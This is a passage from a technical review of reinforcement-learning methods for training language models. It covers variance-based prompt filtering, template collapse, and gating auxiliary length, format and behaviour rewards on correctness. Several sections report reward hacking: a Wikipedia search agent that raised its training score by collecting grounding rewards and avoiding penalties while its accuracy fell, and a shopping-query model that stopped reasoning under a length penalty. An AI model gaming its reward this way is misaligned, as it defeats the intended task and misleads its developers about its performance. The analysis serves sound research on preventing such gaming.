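*RAGEN-2* (Wang and colleagues, April 2026), a study of agents, makes the fullest case for filtering. It describes a failure that entropy does not reveal, which it calls template collapse. For example, an agent solving box-pushing puzzles might write for every board that it should check the walls, plan a route and push the nearest box. If it varies the wording, entropy stays high even though the reasoning no longer depends on the board.

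Their measure comes from a standard identity in information theory. With $X$ for the input and $Z$ for the reasoning,

$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

The total variety of the reasoning, $H(Z)$, is the sum of its variety for a given input, $H(Z\mid X)$, and the mutual information $I(X;Z)$, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input. Entropy monitoring tracks only $H(Z\mid X)$, which stays high in template collapse while $I(X;Z)$ falls towards zero.

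Nobody can compute the mutual information of long texts exactly, so they estimate it from the training batch. They take $G$ pieces of reasoning for each of $P$ prompts and compute how probable the model finds each piece under every prompt in the batch:

$$\hat I=\frac1{PG}\sum_{i,k}\frac1{|Z_{i,k}|}\Big[\log p_\theta(Z_{i,k}\mid X_i)-\log\frac1P\sum_{j}p_\theta(Z_{i,k}\mid X_j)\Big]$$

The first term uses the prompt that produced the reasoning, and the second averages over all the prompts. If the reasoning fits every prompt equally well, the difference is zero. A simpler version counts how often the true prompt gives the reasoning the highest probability. With 64 prompts, a fully collapsed model would score about 1.6%, the rate expected by chance. Neither version needs a second model.

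In runs without filtering, this measure fell well before the success rate did. Across runs with different entropy, KL and filter settings, its best version had a modest rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. Wang and colleagues also cite reasoning getting shorter in eight environments as a sign of collapse, but the Sokoban example comes from a run with their filter on.

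### Gradients sorted by reward variance

To explain the collapse, Wang and colleagues sorted prompts by reward variance into six equal buckets and measured the gradients in each. The task gradient grew steadily from the lowest-variance bucket to the highest, while the combined gradient of the KL and entropy terms stayed about the same. They argue that these regularization terms dominate on low-variance prompts and, because the terms don't depend on the task in the prompt, erase the differences between the model's responses to different inputs.

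The paper contradicts itself about the lowest bucket. The main text says the task gradient nearly vanishes there, but the figure's caption says task gradients are substantial and carry almost no useful signal. The caption is plausible for PPO, the paper's default algorithm, because even rollouts with identical rewards have non-zero advantages if the critic is wrong. The resulting gradient averages out over many rollouts, but with only 16, noise remains.

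Their filter ranks the prompts in a batch by reward variance and keeps them from the top down until they account for a share $\rho$ of the total variance, usually 0.9. If eight prompts have variances of 5, 4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, the total is 10 and the filter keeps the first two. In their Sokoban runs it kept 3.2 of 8 prompts on average. It does not sample replacements for the prompts it drops, so training steps took 26 to 41% less time.

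Unlike DAPO's filter, this one also removes groups whose variance is small but not zero. In the arithmetic game Countdown, for example, a wrong expression that uses the right numbers earns 0.1. If half of 16 wrong answers earn that 0.1, the variance is about 0.0025, compared with 0.25 for a group with half its answers correct. This filter would normally drop the all-wrong group, but a filter that checks only for identical rewards would keep it.

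### What the filter gained and lost

Wang and colleagues tested the filter mainly on four tasks: Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle; FrozenLake, a slippery grid with a reward only at the goal; MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics questions; and Countdown, an arithmetic game. The table gives the highest success rate in percent, first without the filter and then with it. All models are versions of Qwen2.5. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO with mean-only normalization.

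| Algorithm and model size | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 0.5B | 3.3 → 26.2 | 19.5 → 19.5 | 10.0 → 9.8 | 23.0 → 22.3 |
| PPO, 1.5B | 17.0 → 23.2 | 36.5 → 38.1 | 80.3 → 87.3 | 56.6 → 58.2 |
| PPO, 3B | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| PPO, 7B | 42.4 → 47.3 | 85.0 → 84.4 | 84.0 → 95.7 | 97.7 → 98.0 |
| DAPO, 3B | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 |
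| GRPO, 3B | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| Dr. GRPO, 3B | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 |

Most of the gain is in Sokoban. An instruction-tuned Qwen model and a Llama model show the same pattern, with gains of 14.2 and 18.8 points in Sokoban and changes of at most 3.7 points elsewhere. Many of the small changes could be chance, because a success rate near 70% on 512 test prompts has a standard error of about 2 points.

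The size of the Sokoban gain is also uncertain. The paper's tables list gains of 8.0, 10.7, 16.0 and 20 points for what appears to be the same comparison, PPO on the 3-billion-parameter model. All four are positive, but the runs evidently vary a lot.

Filtering gives its least consistent results on FrozenLake. GRPO lost 3.0 points there, and 5.0 in a separate set-up with more prompts and fewer attempts at each, but a vision-language model gained 53.5 points with text input and 59.5 with images. Wang and colleagues suggest first checking how much reward variance differs between prompts, by dividing the standard deviation of the variances by their mean. When all prompts are about equally informative, the filter discards useful data. The ratio was above 1.1 in two Sokoban set-ups where filtering helped and 0.33 in the FrozenLake set-up that lost 5.0 points. The check is sensible, but three set-ups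 are too few to set a threshold.

They also tried to show that reward variance causes the difference. They sorted the prompts in each Sokoban batch into quarters by reward variance and trained four models, each on one quarter only.

| Quarter used for training | Reward variance | Success (%) | Input dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1 | 0.95 |
| Second | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5 | 0.93 |
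| Third | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7 | 0.81 |
| Lowest variance | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0 | 0.73 |

Input dependence falls from each quarter to the next, but success is 0.3 points higher in the lowest quarter than in the third, although the paper calls both declines monotone. That difference is well within chance, and the two quarters have almost the same range of variance, so the experiment effectively compares two informative quarters with two uninformative ones. The gap between the two pairs is large. Training on the best two prompts of each batch beat training on all eight, which reached 12.9%.

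### Less regularization or a cleaner task gradient

In the low-variance quarters, the regularization terms have more relative weight, and the task gradient is weaker and noisier. Either difference could explain the results.

The paper's appendix on regularizer dominance does not settle this. It takes the upper limit on the task gradient and turns it into a lower limit on the regularizers' share of the update:

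$$\frac{\|g_{\text{reg}}\|}{\|g_{\text{task}}\|+\|g_{\text{reg}}\|}\;\ge\;\frac{\|g_{\text{reg}}\|}{\|g_{\text{reg}}\|+\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R\mid x)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E\|s\|^2}}$$

When the reward variance is zero, the auxiliary term's share is 1 for any positive coefficient, even if the coefficient is so small that the term hardly changes the model over a whole run. The inequality therefore shows which term is larger but not how much damage that term does. It also assumes that the advantage is the reward minus the prompt's true mean reward, which is not the case for PPO with an inaccurate critic.

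The KL penalty is unlikely to cause template collapse, because it pulls the model towards the reference, which responds differently to different inputs. Wang and colleagues prove in another appendix that a model close enough to the reference in KL divergence has nearly the same mutual information. In their training curves, the measure stayed stable in runs that used KL or entropy regularization as the intervention, much as it did in filtered runs, but fell in the unfiltered baseline. An entropy bonus is a more plausible cause because it favours the same uniform distribution for every prompt, but these curves are evidence against it too.

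The differences between algorithms suggest that noise causes more of the harm than regularization does. Averaged over the four tasks, the filter added 6.9 points under PPO, 2.9 under DAPO, 2.4 under GRPO and 0.8 under Dr. GRPO. (The paper lists 3.7 for GRPO, which does not match its four results.) PPO has critic errors on low-variance prompts, and GRPO's division enlarges small accidental differences in reward. Dr. GRPO has neither problem. If regularization caused most of the harm, Dr. GRPO should have benefited about as much as the others, provided the coefficients were the same. Dr. GRPO had also learned much less on FrozenLake to begin with, so this comparison is only suggestive.

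Another experiment kept all the prompts but only the best and worst attempts at each. Success in Sokoban rose from 12.9% to 16.8% even though the regularization terms still acted on every prompt, so a stronger task signal explains at least some of the improvement. Measured input dependence fell from 0.83 to 0.20 in the same run, which fits the regularization account but also means that success and input dependence can move in opposite directions.

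The best evidence against the regularizers is a run trained on the half of the prompts with the lowest variance. Entropy at the run's best point was 5.31, compared with 1.47 when training used the other half, as one would expect if nothing opposed the entropy bonus. Noisy updates could also raise entropy. Wang and colleagues prove that independent updates with zero mean still move the parameters away from their starting point, and that the squared distance grows in proportion to the number of steps. Neither explanation predicts that the low-variance run would still reach 29% success, more than the 17% of the unfiltered run in the same set of experiments.

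With group-based advantages, a group whose rewards are all equal adds no gradient or noise to the task term. Dropping it scales the remaining task gradient and its noise by the same factor, so the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't change. Filtering can improve that ratio only by replacing the dropped groups, as in DAPO, or by also dropping groups with small non-zero reward variance, as in RAGEN-2. DAPO's 8-point gain shows that filtering with replacement can help even when there are no regularizers to suppress.

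Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, came closer to separating the two explanations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on hard problems that it solved in at most one of 16 attempts. At a success rate of 1 in 16, about 60% of groups of eight attempts would contain no successes. Training was unstable with KL and entropy terms. Removing those terms from zero-variance prompts reduced the instability but did not eliminate it. Training was most stable and reached the highest reward when both terms were removed from all prompts.

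So the regularizers did harm on prompts without signal, as Skywork's argument predicts, but also on prompts with some signal. Cheng and colleagues attribute the instability to the entropy bonus combined with policy gradients that push hard towards rare successes. On easier problems, which the model solved 30 to 60% of the time, the ordinary KL and entropy terms gave the highest reward because they prevented entropy collapse. Their final recipes use no zero-variance filter on either set.

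Wang and colleagues do not report a run with both the KL and entropy terms off. Four PPO runs would be enough for a first answer. Two would use the usual coefficients and two would set both to zero, with the filter on in one run of each pair. If template collapse disappeared when the coefficients were zero and the filter then added nothing, regularization would be the cause. If collapse persisted and the filter still added 10 points or more in Sokoban, the filter's benefit would come from the task gradient. Repeating the test under Dr. GRPO would also remove the critic's errors.

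### The same filter under a length limit

*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used DAPO's filter to shorten reasoning models' answers. It sampled 16 answers per prompt and gave zero reward to any answer longer than a limit, typically 4,000 tokens. This auxiliary rule itself creates prompts without signal, because a correct answer that runs too long scores the same as a wrong one.

At the start, nearly half the prompts were all-fail, mostly because all 16 answers exceeded the token limit. The researchers argue that this biased training towards easy prompts that the model could already answer briefly. Later, all-pass prompts grew to almost 40% of the batch. Without the filter, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit, which the researchers describe as overfitting to easy prompts.

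With dynamic sampling, the model quickly shortened its answers, then lengthened them again to use the space available within the length limit. Harder prompts entered the batch once some of their answers fit within that limit, so the filter worked as a curriculum. The full recipe shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's answers by over 70% without losing accuracy, but it also included batch-wide normalization and a higher clipping limit.

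The filter's effect on length is clearer than the reason for it. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA subtract the group mean before normalizing over the batch, so all-pass prompts have zero advantages and cannot pull the model towards short answers through the reward. A more likely explanation is that the filter replaces the prompts it removes. When half the prompts are all-fail, replacing them with informative ones at least doubles the number of informative prompts in each update.

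### What filtering costs

Reward variance can come from luck rather than differences in answer quality, and the filter keeps the prompt either way. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong and the checker mistakenly accepts 5% of wrong answers, the group has a 56% chance of containing at least one accepted answer and passing the filter. If the checker accepts exactly one, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +3.87. When Wang and colleagues made FrozenLake's moves more random, the filter helped up to 50% randomness, but its benefit disappeared at 80 to 100%.

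How a filter measures variance also affects the results. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) covers tasks without checkable answers, where the reward comes from the probability the model assigns to a reference answer. A filter that averages the variance over all the reference's tokens can let uninformative groups through. On a text-revision task, the win rate was 57.8% without a filter, 58.6% with that filter, and 59.8% with one that measured variance only on the tokens most sensitive to the model's reasoning. On medical questions, the figures were 54.2%, 55.2% and 55.7%, in the same order.

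If a fraction $q$ of prompts lack signal, a developer who replaces them has to sample about $1/(1-q)$ times as many prompts to fill a batch, or five times as many when $q$ is 80%. The ByteDance team found that total training time hardly changed, because the few longest answers largely determine how long generation takes and the model needed fewer steps. That result depends on having hardware that would otherwise sit idle until those answers finish.

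*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports less favourable results. Accuracy peaked around step 75, after which the run with dynamic sampling improved less than the one without and required considerably more sampling. The paper suggests that the filter may remove a prompt's correct answers and leave only inferior ones to compare. But DAPO's filter removes whole prompts, so this explanation would apply only to a different implementation.

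The most serious loss from filtering is hard prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that DAPO gives every prompt the same number of attempts, so it discards most hard prompts and concentrates training on those of medium difficulty. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of 16 attempts will contain both correct and incorrect answers only 28% of the time. The discarded groups had no task gradient anyway, so the filter does not create this bias, but it does throw away the attempts already made. Reinforce-Ada gives hard prompts more attempts. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) similarly widened exploration and reduced the zero-variance rate by 17%, but about 5% of groups still had no variance after all its measures.

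A filter that ranks prompts by variance can also discard real successes. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each of eight problems, solving seven of them half the time and the eighth only once. The eighth has a variance of 0.06, compared with 0.25 for the others, so the RAGEN-2 filter at 0.9 drops it, and the model's first success on a hard problem is left out of the update. DAPO's filter would keep the eighth problem.

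Removing problems permanently is riskier than skipping them for one update. Skywork's first filter excluded every problem the starting model never solved, but Cheng and colleagues found that training can make progress on problems the starting model had failed 128 times. With more attempts per problem, the share of such problems solved at least once rose, though average reward was somewhat lower. Any method that tries to learn from the failed answers would also have to run before the filter discards them.

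## The case for paying auxiliary rewards only on correct answers

Filtering an unsolved prompt out of the batch also discards its auxiliary rewards. A gate keeps the prompt but counts an auxiliary reward only when the task reward is high enough. Verma adopted a gate after the Wikipedia search agent learned to score well without giving good answers.

### A search agent that scored higher and answered worse

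Verma trained the agent on a weighted sum of five scores. The F1 score measured correctness by how many words an answer shared with the reference answer. A grounding term rewarded answers whose words appeared in the passages the agent had retrieved. Three penalties discouraged frequent tool calls, near-duplicate searches and malformed calls. The reward was $F+b$, where $F$ is the F1 score and $b$ is the weighted total of the four behaviour terms.

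At step 500, the agent's answers matched the reference exactly on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact match had fallen to 19.9%. The grounding measure was about 88%, and the agent made about one search per question. At step 1,302, the outputs reached the length limit and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, and training collapsed again at step 1,416.

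An agent that searches once and copies a name from the result would produce figures like these. It collects the grounding reward and avoids all three penalties, whether or not the name is right. (Verma's text describes an agent that learned to search a lot, which does not fit one search per question.)

Verma is only partly right to blame the form of the sum rather than its coefficients, on the grounds that the behaviour terms add reward whether or not the answer is correct. With small enough coefficients, a fully correct answer always outscores a wrong one. But when every attempt at a question has an F1 score of zero, the behaviour terms determine the update whatever their coefficients.

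The remedy was to multiply the behaviour terms by a gate that depends on correctness:

$$R=F+F\,\sigma(F)\,b,\qquad \sigma(F)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-F}}$$

The gate $F\sigma(F)$ is 0 for an answer that shares no words with the reference, 0.05 at an F1 score of 0.1, 0.31 at 0.5 and 0.73 at 1. A completely wrong answer therefore receives neither the rewards for good behaviour nor the penalties, so it scores the same after twelve duplicate searches as after a single search.

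Verma reports that the gate ended the reward hacking, and then changed one part of the set-up at a time.

| Change | Outcome |
|---|---|
| No behaviour terms, F1 score only | Collapsed with excessive searching; stopped at about step 600 |
| No gate, plain weighted sum | Survived, but performed worse and declined |
| Constant gate | Worst of the four |
| Gate kept, Clip-Cov removed | Survived, but accuracy was erratic |

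Each row appears to be a single run, and the rows are hard to reconcile. Training with the plain sum survived here but collapsed in the original run. Clip-Cov, the entropy control that this ablation apparently kept, may explain the difference. A constant gate is a weighted sum with different coefficients, so the second and third rows test nearly the same reward. Verma concludes that the gate improves training quality but is not needed to prevent collapse, which is about as much as four runs can support. Three more runs were each meant to remove one behaviour term, but one ran out of memory, one is on hold, and one has not started.

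The first row counts against the simplest remedy, dropping the behaviour terms. Other search agents trained on correctness alone have had similar trouble. In *search r1 does the model actually learn to search* (2026), most runs eventually collapsed. In *CriticSearch* (2025), training on the final outcome alone collapsed after about 400 steps, and adding a separate signal for each search largely prevented this. Such agents don't always search excessively. In the first study, those trained with GRPO settled at one or two searches out of an allowed three.

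### What a smooth gate does

Verma prefers a smooth gate to an on–off switch partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but policy-gradient training does not need a differentiable reward. The update multiplies $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ by the reward without differentiating the reward. The expected reward, $\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)R(y)$, is a smooth function of the parameters even if $R$ jumps, because only the probabilities depend on the parameters. The F1 score changes in jumps anyway, since it is computed from word counts.

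Verma's other reason is sounder. A smooth gate rewards a partly correct, well-grounded answer slightly more than a partly correct guess, whereas a switch set at full correctness gives neither any behaviour reward. A switch can also add noise, because a small change in wording may turn the whole behaviour reward on or off.

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) applied a length penalty only to answers that scored above a threshold. They tested this in chat training, where a learned model gives each answer a continuous score. Every threshold they tried led to lower scores than ordinary GRPO and to answers shorter than the original model's. They attribute these results to the discontinuity at the threshold. A simpler explanation is that the penalty can make an answer just above the threshold worth less than one just below it.

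Standard-deviation normalization can cancel a smooth gate. If all answers in a group have the same F1 score, they share the same gate value, and normalization cancels that value as it would a coefficient, unless the value is exactly zero.

This can happen on plainly wrong answers. If the reference answer is "Lake Victoria", the answer "Lake Tanganyika" has one of two words right and an F1 score of 0.5. Suppose all eight attempts give that answer, four with a behaviour total of 0.2 and four with 0. Their rewards are about 0.56 and 0.50, and their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for right and wrong answers in an evenly split group. The gate was supposed to cut the influence of behaviour by more than two thirds, but it has no effect on the advantages.

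With mean-only normalization, the advantages would be about ±0.03, compared with ±0.1 without a gate. Verma had switched to mean-only normalization earlier in the project, so the gate may have worked as intended in those runs. Under GRPO's usual formula, a gate has to close completely below some score to protect a group like this one, which brings back the jump the smooth gate was meant to remove.

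### Length penalties on failed answers

When every answer is wrong, a length penalty rewards the shortest one. If a group of eight has seven wrong answers of 6,000 tokens and one wrong guess of 500, GRPO gives the guess an advantage of +2.65 at any positive penalty coefficient. This is the same advantage that a lone correct answer in the group would get without the penalty. The update reinforces giving up early on a problem where longer reasoning might have led to a first correct answer.

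Shorter wrong answers can still get positive advantages when the length reward for wrong answers is capped at zero. Li and colleagues list the rule used for the reasoning model Kimi k1.5, which penalizes a wrong answer if it is longer than the midpoint between the group's shortest and longest answers and otherwise gives it zero. When every answer in a group is wrong, the penalties pull the mean below zero, so the shorter answers get positive advantages. Training collapsed when Li and colleagues tried this rule. They attribute the collapse to adding a length term without a gate, but they did not test that explanation separately.

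In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) directly compared gated and ungated length rewards. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to stop once it had enough information, and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Answers that earn a length reward | Length coefficient | Accuracy coefficient | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
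| None | 0 | 0.9 | 62.4 | 3,974 |
| Correct only | 1.0 | 0.9 | 63.3 | 2,710 |
| Correct only | 1.0 | 1.5 | 62.4 | 4,547 |
| Correct only | 1.5 | 1.0 | 60.3 | 4,482 |
| All | 1.0 | 0.9 | 60.2 | 4,658 |

At the same coefficients, the gate improved accuracy by 3.1 points and shortened answers by 42%. Han and colleagues explain that without the gate, short wrong answers and long correct ones receive similar rewards. If the ungated run used the same length formula for every answer, the shortest wrong answer could receive more than the longest correct one, 1.19 against 0.95 before adding the format reward.

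That explains the lower accuracy better than the longer answers. The ungated model wrote more than the one with no length reward. The gated models also wrote about 4,500 tokens when only the coefficients changed, so unstable training may explain the difference in length as much as the gate does. Because the method builds on DAPO, the runs may also have filtered out all-fail groups, in which case the comparison covers only mixed groups.

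*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more dramatic failure in a model that predicts what a shopper will search for next. The model writes a short rationale and then a query, and automatic checks and a judge model together score the query's quality.

| Training reward | Query quality (%) | Outputs with reasoning (%) | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 65.5 | 92.0 | 52 |
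| Quality only | 73.2 | 97.0 | 62 |
| Quality and a length penalty on all outputs | 64.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Quality gate and a fixed token budget | 74.0 | 97.4 | 42 |
| Full method | 78.6 | 98.5 | 14 |

With the ungated penalty, quality at first reached 72.8% with a median of only six reasoning tokens, but the model then stopped reasoning almost entirely. Its queries still read well, scoring 0.81 for expression compared with 0.76 under the quality-only reward, but their score for being grounded in the shopper's behaviour fell from 0.76 to 0.39.

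The fourth row adds both a quality gate, which restricts the penalty to outputs of acceptable quality, and a budget below which further shortening earns nothing. The budget alone would have removed the incentive to delete the last few tokens of reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gate, which the RecGPT team calls the essential safeguard.

### What a gated penalty still does in mixed groups

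Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, argue that wrong answers distort a length penalty even when it applies only to correct ones. In their analysis, a correct answer of length $\ell$ earns $1-\gamma\ell$ and a wrong one earns 0. If $n$ of $G$ answers are correct and those average $\bar L$ tokens, subtracting the group mean gives a correct answer the advantage

$$A=\Big(1-\frac nG\Big)-\gamma\Big(\ell-\frac nG\,\bar L\Big)$$

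So the formula compares an answer's length with $\frac nG\bar L$ instead of $\bar L$. If two of eight answers are correct and those two average 6,000 tokens, the baseline is 1,500 tokens, and a correct answer of average length is penalized as if it were 4,500 tokens too long.

The algebra is right, but the distortion is smaller than it looks. The difference in advantage between two correct answers is still $\gamma$ times their difference in length, however many wrong answers the group contains. A correct answer of average length gets an advantage of $(1-\frac nG)(1-\gamma\bar L)$, which is positive as long as the penalty is less than the reward for being correct. If all the correct answers are equally long, standard-deviation normalization removes the extra penalty.

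Peng and colleagues also object that a fixed penalty on length penalizes difficult problems most, because their correct answers tend to be long. They therefore compare the lengths of correct answers only with one another, and multiply the resulting penalty by the share of answers in the group that are correct. Without that multiplication, accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition was 21.9% instead of 26.5%, although this is a difference of between one and two problems out of 30.

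In their main results, however, an ordinary linear penalty lowered accuracy most on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, to 76.1% from 85.1% for training without a penalty. Answers there averaged 421 tokens instead of 1,921. On AIME 2025, accuracy was 23.3% instead of 25.0%. If that penalty was gated as in their formula, the gate gave little protection on problems where most answers were already correct.

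### The case for penalizing long failures

A gated length term gives a model no incentive to stop early on a problem it cannot solve, and those attempts are often the longest. In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that about 10% of their model's outputs were abnormally long because they repeated themselves. They scored answers over the length limit −1, below the 0 they gave other wrong answers. DAPO's length penalty also applies to wrong answers, but DLER's limit does not score longer failures lower.

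The extra penalty can reinforce wrong answers. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and one exceeds the length limit, the overlong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. Tan and colleagues therefore replace any positive advantage of a wrong answer with zero after normalization. The seven then have no direct effect on the update, while the overlong answer keeps its −2.65. Tan and colleagues also raise the advantage of every correct answer to at least the smallest positive one in the group, so that a length penalty never suppresses a correct answer.

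With their full method, a 7-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 71.1% with 4,656 tokens per answer, compared with 71.3% and 7,263 tokens for plain GRPO. The method also penalizes redundant steps after the model first reaches the correct answer, so the shorter answers are not due only to how it treats failures.

The argument is strong for answers that repeat themselves until they hit the length limit, since those cannot succeed. It is weaker for wrong answers of ordinary length, because when all eight attempts in a group fail, we can't tell whether the problem is beyond the model or a ninth attempt would have solved it.

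Length penalties applied only to correct answers also seem to shorten wrong ones. Li and colleagues used a reward that did not depend on length when the answer was wrong, yet average length on AIME 2025 fell from 14,032 tokens to 8,582. Since 53% of the answers were still wrong, the average could hardly have fallen that far unless the wrong ones became shorter too.

### Format rewards and readable answers

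Rewarding format on failed answers can likewise raise the format score without improving task performance. Verma mentions earlier work in which the format score rose while accuracy stayed flat, and considers the search agent's collapse a larger version of the same problem. The RecGPT model's fluent but poorly grounded queries are a related case, though the incentive there came from a length penalty.

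Paying a format reward only on correct answers usually has the same effect as removing it. When a checker can read only answers in the required layout, every correct answer also earns the format reward. A format reward of $c$ then raises the score of every correct answer from 1 to $1+c$ and leaves wrong answers at 0, and standard-deviation normalization cancels the difference. The practical choice is therefore between rewarding layout on wrong answers too and not rewarding it at all.

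The argument for rewarding correct formatting even on wrong answers is that a model must write answers the checker can read before it can earn the task reward. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time but uses the required layout only 5% of the time, independently of whether it is right. The checker then records a success in 1% of attempts, and 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no recorded success. If the model learns to use the layout 95% of the time, recorded success rises to 19% and the share of groups with no success falls to 19%, even though the model is no better at mathematics. In this situation, a format reward on wrong answers helps the model earn the task reward for problems it can already solve.

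Supervised training can teach the layout instead. The RecGPT team considers reliably parseable output necessary before optimizing reasoning length, and first trains the model on examples. Reinforcement learning on quality alone then cut format failures from 2.5% to 0.12%. Once a model mostly follows the layout, the task reward may therefore be enough to teach it the rest, and a separate format reward on failed answers may add little.

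### Multiplying rewards instead of adding them

Li and colleagues build the gate into the reward by multiplication. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, uses

$$R'_i=R_i\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

where $R_i$ is the task reward, $\ell_i$ the answer's length and $\bar\ell$ the average length in the group. With their setting for mathematics, $\alpha=0.33$, a correct answer keeps 75% of its reward at average length, 86% at half that length and 60% at twice it. A wrong answer with a task reward of 0 stays at 0 whatever its length. Every correct answer also outscores every wrong one, which an additive penalty guarantees only if its coefficient is small enough.

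When the researchers added a length penalty to the reward instead of using the multiplicative form, task performance fell at every coefficient they tried. They show that the multiplicative form is identical to a gated penalty under right-or-wrong scoring, so this comparison is more informative about gating than about multiplication itself. The table compares their method with plain GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model.

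| Benchmark | GRPO score | Rescaled score | GRPO tokens | Rescaled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 57.1 | 60.1 | 11,079 | 7,923 |
| AIME 2025 | 44.7 | 46.9 | 12,540 | 8,582 |
| MATH500 | 92.1 | 94.0 | 5,006 | 1,764 |
| LiveCodeBench | 42.4 | 41.6 | 10,956 | 7,504 |

Setting $\alpha=1$ made answers much shorter but improved accuracy less over the starting model, so a larger $\alpha$ is not always better. Li and colleagues choose the largest $\alpha$ at which an average-length answer with the top reward almost never gets a negative advantage. They also filter out groups in which every answer earns the top reward.

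Multiplication is meant to extend the gate to graded rewards, but it protects less there. At $\alpha=0.33$, a short answer with a task reward of 0.5 can score 0.43 while a better but longer one with 0.6 scores 0.36, so the model can still be rewarded for giving a shorter, worse answer. If all answers in a group have the same low but positive task reward, that reward cancels in the normalization, as in the Lake Tanganyika example. Li and colleagues' claim that the length signal fades when rewards are low holds only if the task rewards differ enough to dominate the spread.

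Chat training used a far smaller $\alpha$ of 0.00133, so the effect of length is tiny compared with ordinary differences in the learned score. On one chat benchmark, Qwen3-8B then scored 92.8 with 1,178 tokens per answer, compared with a score of 90.6 and 2,343 tokens per answer under GRPO.

### A one-sided rule for failed attempts

*Mosaic* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that applies to both successes and failures but treats them differently. Its agents browse the web over several sessions, for example by summarizing the work so far and continuing from the summary. Among successful attempts, the rule favours those with fewer sessions. Among failures, it favours those with more, on the assumption that an agent that stopped early may not have searched enough. Penalizing long failures would do the opposite. Which approach is right depends on whether agents fail because they stop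 too soon or because they ramble.

The method ranks attempts by session count within each outcome and converts the rank to a number $u_i$ from −1 for the fewest sessions to +1 for the most. In a mixed group, it multiplies the ordinary advantage by $1-\rho u_i$, with $\rho$ below 1, so the session count can change the size of an advantage but not its sign. In an all-fail group, where the ordinary advantage is zero, it uses

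$$A_i=\beta_0\min(u_i,0)$$

For five failed attempts with one, two, three, four and five sessions, the advantages are $-\beta_0$, $-0.5\beta_0$, 0, 0 and 0, respectively. The update discourages the attempts that stopped early but does not directly reinforce any failure. Because the rule sets the advantage directly, normalization cannot cancel $\beta_0$, so the penalty keeps its intended size.

The rule can also encourage pointless work. It ranks attempts relative to each other, so on a question the agent never solves, some attempts count as too short unless all of them use the same number of sessions. This would push the agent to open more sessions until it reached a limit, even if the extra sessions achieved nothing. In groups with both successes and failures, the preference for successes with fewer sessions counteracts this pressure.

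On BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 hard web-research questions, the method raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter agent that summarizes its work from 35.3% to 38.9%, and reduced the average number of sessions from 3.17 to 2.35. With an agent that delegates work to subagents, accuracy rose from 31.4% to 32.5%. Xu and colleagues also score each session by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer, so it is unclear how much of these gains comes from the all-fail rule.

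### When the gate never opens

The main objection to gating, which Verma acknowledges, is that it removes the auxiliary rewards where the task reward gives no help. If almost every attempt scores zero, almost none earns an auxiliary reward, and the agent is back to training on the task reward alone. In Burda and colleagues' maze, gating would have blocked the curiosity reward that led agents to the goal.

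A gated term also stays ineffective for some time after the first success. Under right-or-wrong scoring, it can only rank correct answers against each other, so it needs at least two in a group. In a group of eight with one correct answer, normalization gives that answer an advantage of +2.65 whatever its length. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, 34% of groups of eight contain at least one correct answer, but only 6% contain two or more. At a success rate of 30%, 74% contain two or more. The delay is useful for a length penalty, because there is little reason to shorten solutions that the model can barely find, but it makes gating unsuitable for a term meant to help the model find them.

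Verma replies that training should first produce some successes, through supervised training on examples, partial credit, or a curriculum that starts with easier tasks, and only then limit auxiliary rewards to correct answers. The RecGPT team uses supervised training and waits until the model produces enough useful candidates to compare. Partial credit is less safe because it lets answers that are still wrong earn auxiliary rewards. If those answers all earn the same credit, standard-deviation normalization restores the auxiliary terms to full strength.

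Another reply is to gate only some of the terms on correctness. Brevity, few tool calls and an efficient search are qualities of a good solution, and a model loses little by learning them after it can solve the task. Curiosity and readable formatting can help produce the first recorded success, but only if they are also rewarded on failed attempts. Verma's grounding term is harder to classify. Rewarding it on failures might teach an agent to use its sources, but it may also have taught Verma's agent to copy the wrong name from them.

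The experiments provide little evidence about these replies, because their models already succeeded fairly often. Verma's agent answered about a quarter of held-out questions exactly at step 500, 48% of the RecGPT model's outputs met the quality standard before reinforcement learning, and the model that Han and colleagues trained could already solve 29% of AIME 2024 problems. None of these studies compares a gated with an ungated reward on a task where the starting model almost never succeeds.

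## The case that the normalization is at fault

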